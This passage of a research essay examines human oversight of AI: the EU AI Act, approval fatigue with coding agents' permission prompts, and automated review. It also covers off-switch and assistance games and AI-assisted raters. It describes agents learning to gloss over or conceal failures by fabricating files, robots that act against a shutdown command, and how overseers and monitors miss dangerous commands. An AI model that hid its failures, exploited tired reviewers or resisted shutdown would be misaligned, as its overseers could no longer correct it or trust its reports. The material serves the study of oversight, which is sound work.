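The AI Act reflects sociotechnical thinking in provisions that go beyond the stop button. Overseers must have authority and support as well as training, and deployers must report problems to the provider. The Act provides some basis for real-time oversight because Article 14 equips the people who watch the system, for systemic oversight because the provider receives information from its users, and for compliance oversight because public authorities can intervene.

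The Act does not require joint optimisation. The provider decides on the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, and the deployer then arranges people's work around them. Nobody has to design the two together or consider whether a different division of work would be safer. The deployer's freedom to organise its own resources is understandable in a law that covers both hospitals and border posts, but it leaves decisions about workload, staffing and incentives, which mattered most in Durham and Tempe, largely outside the rules on oversight.

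The weakness is clearest in the rule on automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, as though it were mainly a gap in their knowledge. But a doctor who knows about the bias may still rely too much on the system when there are many scans to get through. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The quality of the overseer's job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions of Sterz and colleagues with research on work design, and recommends that overseers have a stimulating task, some autonomy and a sense that they contribute something, none of which Article 14 requires.

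The draft standard may supply part of what is missing. According to its table of contents, published by DIN, it covers how quickly an overseer must react, how to handle overload, and when to review who has been assigned to oversight. It also has a section on testing for automation bias, which could provide some of the evidence Green wanted. For facial recognition and similar systems, it covers how to keep the reviewers independent of each other. How much of it is binding will depend on the final wording, and providers can choose another way to comply.

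The draft also covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Bainbridge would have required either a reliable automatic response in such cases or no system at all. Gaube and colleagues expect the problem to arise with groups of AI agents that act together, and suggest that developers may have to build in limits on what the agents can do before deployment.

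## Coding agents that ask for permission: oversight in 2026

Software developers already oversee AI agents in real time, often many times an hour. Coding agents, which write and change software, have usually had to ask the user to approve each risky action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this approval of single actions as "already showing strain". By late 2026, the makers of two leading coding agents had begun handing most approvals to another program.

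### One session, three jobs

Suppose a developer who maintains the hospital pharmacy's software asks a coding agent to add a warning for unusually high doses. The agent proposes a plan: read the code that handles prescriptions, write the check, test it and update the database. The developer accepts, and the agent starts on a long series of small actions, opening files, editing them and running commands. When an action would exceed its permissions, such as installing a package or connecting to the database, the agent shows the command and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. At the end, it reports that the warning works and all tests pass.

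The developer has three roles in this session, one more than Uber gave its operator in Tempe, who had to watch the road and record events. The developer benefits from the agent's work and wants the warning finished by Friday. They supervise the agent, so they have to notice if it misunderstands the task. They are also the safety check, the only person who can stop a command that would delete patient records. Wanting to finish by Friday gives them a reason to rush that check.

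Both the code and the agent's actions need checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. The permission prompt may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

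### How long agents work alone, and how often users say yes

The best-known figures on what agents can do come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives each model a time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an agent works alone for eight hours. When METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

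METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, and estimates that horizons based on benchmarks are more than 30 times longer at the same success rate. These are one commentator's calculations, and the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

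Anthropic used usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code, to study how long the agent works without a word from the user. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the median stretch lasted 45 seconds. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Coding agents still tend to need human help with longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, at OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some users also divide their attention among several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

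Figures on approval come from usage records in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and from two surveys, one that Wu and colleagues conducted and one that Salerno, Gao and colleagues report in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage records | Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans |
| Anthropic, usage records | 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off |
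| Wu and colleagues, 203 developers | 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review |
| Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners | 48% say they read requests carefully, 21% approve by default, and 34% have become less careful over time |

Most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve them too, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans is stronger evidence, though users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another. Wu and colleagues add that care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to reviewing actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, and the difference could easily be chance.

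Many users now see few of these prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second AI agent reviews the coding agent's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, a similar system, the default for most individual and team subscribers.

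### The claim that oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's irony of automation, arguing that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Most of its requests are harmless, so users learn to approve them quickly and out of habit, and people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. Users also do less of the work themselves, so experts lose practice and newcomers may never gain the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work.

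The argument combines two effects with different time scales. One is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. It can set in within an afternoon and might pass after a night's sleep. The other is deskilling, the loss of skill through lack of practice, which would probably take months and be harder to reverse. The evidence for fatigue is considerably better than the evidence for deskilling.

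### Experiments, field data and self-reports

Anthropic commissioned the most direct test of approval fatigue. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

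The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product change. Even so, 86 percent is a very high share to miss, and the testers' lower stakes seem unlikely to account for all of it.

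The experiments on deskilling provide less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who found weaker connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This suggests that people think differently while they have help, but not that they become worse at checking an agent's commands.

Field data are closer to real work but leave more room for other explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who observed endoscopists at several centres and warned that they may lose skill after working with AI. Doctors' performance can change for other reasons, though, and endoscopy is different work from software development. For coding agents, the field evidence is mostly about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the user's review.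 In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. People report an agent's mistakes more readily than its successes, so these numbers don't measure how often review fails.

Self-reports are the most plentiful evidence but also the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who find the work of approving dull, and their sources include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. In a more systematic survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. People may misjudge their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 34 percent have become less careful.

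Together, these findings make approval fatigue hard to doubt and deskilling from coding agents plausible. To test deskilling properly, researchers would have to follow the same developers for about a year and measure how well the developers find errors without help.

### From a tired click to a training signal

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which poor oversight could make the agents worse. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they favour.

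The pharmacy agent might finish with two tests failing. It could report, "I changed 14 files. Two tests fail and I don't know why," or "The dose warning is complete and the main tests pass." An alert developer would ask about the remaining tests in either case, but a tired one may question the first report and approve the second. If the company counts approval as success, training will favour the second kind of report, even though nobody there wanted agents that gloss over failures.

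| Link in the loop | How well supported |
|---|---|
| After many requests, users approve with less scrutiny | Observed in Anthropic's experiment |
| The company treats these approvals as signs of success | Companies do evaluate agents by task completion and user disapproval; Mitchell and colleagues assume, but do not show, that tired approvals feed into training |
| Training favours whatever users approve | This is how training on human feedback generally works; its effect with routine approvals is conjecture |
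| Agents produce smoother plans and reports that are easier to skim | Conjecture for agents; users do prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them |
| Users check the smoother output even less | Partly observed: people take fluent style and the presence of citations as signs of accuracy |

The loop is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, with better evidence for its first and last steps than for those in between. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". An agent might also learn where users rarely notice failures and hide its own there. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results, but these don't show that the agents learned to do so from inattentive users.

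Automated review could weaken the loop, because agents would have fewer approvals from tired people to learn from. But if companies trained agents on the reviewing program's decisions instead, agents might learn to do whatever that program approves, including what it approves by mistake.

### Six remedies in one project

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. The table shows how six of these remedies apply to the pharmacy project.

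| Remedy | A possible design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important decisions | Before the agent changes the patient database, the developer must write down which records will change and how to undo it | People tend to dislike interfaces that slow them down |
| Batching | The agent builds the whole dose warning in a separate copy, then shows all its changes together | Large changes are hard to review |
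| Planted errors | The system occasionally shows a dangerous command that cannot run, and records whether the developer approves it | Managers could use the results to punish people |
| Practice without AI | Every second Friday, developers repair a fault in the dosing code by hand | Less work gets done that day |
| Rotation | After two hours of reviewing, the developer changes places with a colleague who has been writing code | The colleague has to catch up on what the agent is doing |
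| Separating the overseer from whoever gains | A developer from another team, who does not share the Friday deadline, approves changes to the database | The hospital needs another person who understands the system |

Friction can work only if important decisions are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, shows that a safeguard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Sandboxes can reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced prompts by 84 percent.

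Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that asking users to decide in advance, another apparent way to save attention, can reduce protection against unwanted actions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that performed 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Some participants first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

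Batching has some indirect support, since users reject plans far more often than single commands. But an agent may not follow its plan, and developers sometimes assume it will. Reviewing the finished changes avoids this problem but can't stop a command from deleting something before the review, so the hospital would need to keep the agent in the sandbox until then.

The last three remedies take working time, which may be why it is harder to win support for them than for a better interface. They are also the ones that address skill and incentives. A clearer prompt won't change the incentives of a developer who gets credit for finishing by Friday and none for rejecting a bad command.

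### Measuring how much an overseer misses

An organisation can test whether its oversight works by planting errors. Airport security similarly adds images of forbidden items to the X-rays of real bags. If the hospital plants 50 dangerous commands among the 5,000 requests a developer reviews over three months, and the developer approves 15 of them, the developer has missed 30% of the planted commands.

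miss rate = planted errors approved ÷ planted errors shown = 15 ÷ 50 = 30 percent

With only 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 17 and 43 percent.

The miss rate also allows a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose the developer caught 14 genuinely dangerous requests over the same period. If these were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the developer caught 70 percent of them, so the total would be 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, and the developer would have missed about six. Given the margin of error, the number missed could be anywhere from three to eleven.

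The hospital can then check when the misses happened. If the developer missed 4 of 25 planted errors (16 percent) in the first hour of a session and 11 of 25 (44 percent) after that, shorter sessions would be worth trying, although the samples are small.

A developer who rejects every request has a miss rate of zero but gets no work done, so the hospital also has to count how many safe requests the developer rejects. The planted errors may also improve the developer's performance, because people notice failures better when failures are more common. The developer may become less vigilant after the test ends, in which case the measured miss rate would be too low.

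By the same formula, the miss rate in Anthropic's test was 86 percent. But each tester saw only one planted command, so this group rate is little evidence of how often any one tester would miss them.

### Will people adapt, will tools suffice, will alignment make oversight unnecessary?

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Experienced users do behave differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more often as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki, the share eventually passes 40 percent, but users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have learned to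 watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving every command.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, since knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people careful. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Experienced users have adapted, but it is unclear whether interrupting agents lets them catch the errors they used to miss when approving actions.

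The case that better tools will suffice is stronger. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, whereas people approved most of them, and auto mode was not subject to fatigue. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't clearly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it also favors auto mode.

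Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but object that explanations can mislead and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of the right expertise. Auto mode also missed 11 percent of the commands in the test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For routine requests, the evidence favours the program. People would then handle only the rare, difficult cases, as Bainbridge warned, so the organisational remedies would matter more.

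The remaining objection is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. If an agent reliably does what its user intends and reports its own failures, a distracted human adds little besides delay. Some recent models already need less protection from attacks that hide instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with permission checks switched off, these attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

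Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown alignment to be good enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that safety frameworks and regulations still call for it. They add that users want conflicting things, so even a very good agent will sometimes get a request wrong. Their best argument is that alignment partly depends on oversight. If companies use people's judgements to train an agent, poor judgements can make it less aligned. Better alignment should still reduce how much people have to check. But a 97 percent approval rate doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy, because users who had stopped reading the prompts would approve about as often.

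## Assistance games: cooperation as AI safety researchers defined it

A machine can learn something about what a user wants from the user's approval, provided the user had a reason to approve. AI safety researchers have built a mathematical theory of cooperation on this idea. In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

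*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the best-known version of an assistance game. It begins with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Designers can easily get this purpose wrong. If they reward a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

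### One reward, known to one player

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward, a number that scores the results. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward they are after. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this for alignment. A robot that watches people in the morning might adopt their goal as its own and learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to fetch coffee for them. The method also assumes that people act as they would if no robot were there. Someone making coffee as efficiently as possible would not stop to explain the steps or show the robot where the spare coffee is, as a good teacher would.

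"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes an alternative: a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward. In the paper's example, the human makes two office items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes a much larger batch.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and whose turn it is |
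| *A*ᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each |
| *A*ᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items always join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human sees | Any number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
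| *R* | The reward both players receive, which depends on the state, their actions and θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| *P*₀ | The probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know | No items yet; every θ equally likely |
| γ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | 1, if the robot's batch counts in full |

The robot's "belief" is the probability it assigns to each value of θ, and it updates this whenever the human acts. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. If the human makes two staples, a robot that assumes the human took the best immediate option concludes only that θ is below 0.5, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The extra 4.1 from the robot's production outweighs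 the 0.02 the human gave up.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without explicit instructions to do either. In their simulations of a navigation task with 500 different rewards, the robot estimated the reward more accurately from demonstrations chosen for teaching than from expert demonstrations. However, a program played the human, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way. The best pair of strategies also assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow their half.

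### When it pays to leave the switch alone

The same four researchers used this framework to ask whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot is considering one action, and only the human knows its value, *U*. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
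- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, because the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might make a mistake.

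People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They assume that people make fewer errors as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of errors. In the simplest, the human chooses wrongly with a fixed probability *e*.

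Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise:

acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

deferring = 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

The first term for deferring covers the good actions that the human allows, and the second covers the bad ones they allow by mistake. (The second term is misprinted in the main theorem of Wängberg and colleagues but correct in the proof.) Deferring is better than acting only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

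Now suppose the action is good with probability 0.6. Acting yields −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which yields 0. Deferring yields 6 − 14*e*, which is above 0 when *e* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Human's error rate *e* | Deferring, if the action is good with probability 0.9 | Deferring, if the action is good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
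| 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Best option without the human | 7.0 (act) | 0 (switch off) |

A more uncertain robot thus has reason to defer to a much less reliable human. But within each column the robot is the same, so whether it should defer depends only on the overseer's error rate. Human factors researchers have been measuring that rate, and what raises it, since Mackworth's vigilance experiments.

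Their work also suggests that a single error rate is not enough to describe an overseer. If the overseer rejects a share *f* of good actions and approves a share *m* of bad ones, deferring in the first case is worth 9 − 9*f* − 2*m*. In Anthropic's test of approval fatigue, people approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. With that miss rate and no rejections of good actions, deferring would be worth 7.28, slightly more than acting alone. If the overseer also rejected more than about 3 percent of good actions, deferring would no longer be better.

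These sums assign no value to the human's time. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original results depend on this assumption, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). If each question subtracts 1 from the utility in the first example, deferring is better only while *e* is below 1/11, half the earlier limit.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

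### The game beside Hoc's definition

In Hoc's theory, cooperating agents manage their interference with each other's goals. The theory differs from the assistance game on most of the points that mattered in the air traffic control experiments.

| | Hoc's cooperation | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Each agent has goals, which may conflict | One shared reward; problems arise because the robot doesn't know it |
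| Number of agents | Defined for two, and applied to two controllers with a program | Usually one human and one robot |
| Organisation | Roles matter, such as which controller allocates the work | None |
| Fatigue | Workload varies, and the division of tasks can vary with it | At most a fixed error rate |
| Who models whom | Each should keep track of the other, but the human does most of it | The robot infers the human's goal, and the human anticipates its inferences |

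The difference partly reflects where each theory came from. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that AI safety researchers borrowed core principles from economic game theory for this problem, whereas early work on human-robot interaction was close to human factors.

The game adds to Hoc's theory a machine that is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Controllers often cut short the detours that STAR's wide safety margin produced. A program designed as a player in an assistance game could treat each intervention as a sign that the controllers would accept a smaller margin. In Hoc's terms, it would learn part of the common frame of reference without anyone having to type it in.

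Fatigue is hard to add to the model. Suppose the overseer's error rate rises from 0.1 in the morning to 0.25 by late afternoon. In the first example, the value of deferring falls from 7.9 to 6.25, so a robot that tracked the change correctly would ask in the morning and act alone later. That is the best policy if the robot's probabilities are right, but if they are wrong, the robot stops asking when the overseer is least likely to notice the error.

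The last row of the table also leaves out the difficulty that the robot has to guess how much the human is thinking about it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes this as a series of levels. A level-0 human acts as though alone, and a level-1 robot assumes that the human does so. A level-2 human anticipates how that robot will interpret each action, and a level-3 robot assumes that the human is doing this.

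In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires a block at the side, while shape B can be continued equally well with a block at the side or on top. The human wants A and adds a block at the side. The level-1 robot calculates that someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time. It therefore raises its probability for A from *b* to 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*), so a robot that started at 0.25 reaches only 0.4 and finishes shape B. Putting the block on top would also have led to B, so the human has no move that gets A built.

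A level-3 robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step whenever each goal has an action that can single it out. Critics had worried that the reasoning fails with people who aren't trying to send signals. The reply is that such a robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

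### Objections to the assistance game

Much of the criticism concerns what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, observe that a machine that had learned human preferences perfectly would hardly need correcting. The off switch is therefore most valuable when the learning has failed, a case the proof does not cover.

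*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the robot's reward function. Half the time, the action is disastrous, with a true value of −50, but a robot with the wrong sign values it at +54 and takes it whatever the human says. This happens in 5 percent of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5, more than the human can gain from the whole game. Wiring the robot to obey a shutdown command makes the game worthwhile again, unless the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey argues that safety should rest on one small, verified part rather than on a flawless model of human values. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off in Tempe, was a separate safeguard of roughly this kind.

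Carey's objection seems decisive against relying on a robot's uncertainty alone. But it doesn't rule out combining an uncertain robot with a separate override, and each would cover some of the other's failures.

A robot may also have reason not to defer to a human who makes no mistakes. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits.

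| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. If the assistant could pass on everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to the human. But Garber and colleagues also prove that partial communication sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

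Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. A tired user's click, for instance, might reflect habit. *Human Control* (2023) works out when a robot in an assistance game would shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it, though overseers find it hard to stay vigilant.

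Other critics doubt that there is a θ to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, no true reward function exists, and even a robot that is uncertain about the human's reward function wrongly assumes that there is one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds from within the theory. In its model, the human can send the robot messages about their preferences, and the robot still always defers to a fully rational human. The objection matters little for paperclips but more in a hospital pharmacy, where the manager wants speed, the pharmacist wants time to check, and neither represents the patient.

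The games are also very hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially, but studies before *AssistanceZero* (2025) still mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. For games that the same pair plays repeatedly, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient methods with a guarantee. With these methods, the pair will approach at least 63 percent of the best possible result. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under standard assumptions about what computers can do quickly.

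### The human as a rater

Companies that train language models mostly use a simpler method, learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version with three processes. A program chooses actions that earn reward according to its current estimate of the reward, people say which they prefer in each pair of short clips of its behaviour, and the program revises its estimate to fit their answers.

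The human does much less here than in an assistance game. Raters judge finished behaviour, and the program has no reason to ask them anything or to hold back when it is unsure. Garber and colleagues cite an argument by Rohin Shah and others that assistance games are better because the machine learns and acts under a single policy, so it can ask a question when the answer would change what it does. With feedback alone, training can reward work whose flaws raters cannot see, as might happen when tired users approve a coding agent's work.

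As AI output gets harder to judge, researchers have begun to give raters AI help, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight. One AI system may criticise another's answer, or two may argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report mixed results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. One AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety work, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Both papers treat the design of such help as a problem in human-computer interaction.

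### Dividing the judging between people and AI

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Human raters had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed with the majority. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the researchers used the human verdict instead.

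| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The division worked because human raters were right more often than the AI on the uncertain sentences, 71.3 percent of the time compared with 60.5 percent. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with its evidence made them more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI was right, and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong.

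These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers picked the 62 percent threshold because it did well on the same sentences, and some raters who saw the evidence may have had practice from earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters with no help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 percent. By then, seeing the evidence no longer improved their judgements, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgements worse.

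A larger study suggests that the result doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three raters were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. The groups and Sonnet often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

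Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to tell which member of a pair to believe. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better member alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was a weak guide. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

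AI help made the raters less useful as a check. In one version, they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and usually filled in its own answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's help and by a similar amount with Gemini's. The researchers did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed. But both kinds of help showed raters the AI's answers, which had misled them in the earlier study.

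In off-switch game terms, Sonnet's help raised *m*, the share of the machine's mistakes that the overseer lets through, from about 63 to 79 percent. Average accuracy would not have revealed this increase. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They want to test this approach on answers the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because a system that divides work between the AI and people by confidence may never send those answers to a person.

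## Why AI safety research has made limited use of this literature

In 1985, Woods worried that people who could only accept or override a computer's answer would do it badly. AI safety researchers who design help for human raters are now working on much the same problem. They seem to have used the older research less than one might expect, though it is hard to show how much less.

### How far apart the fields are

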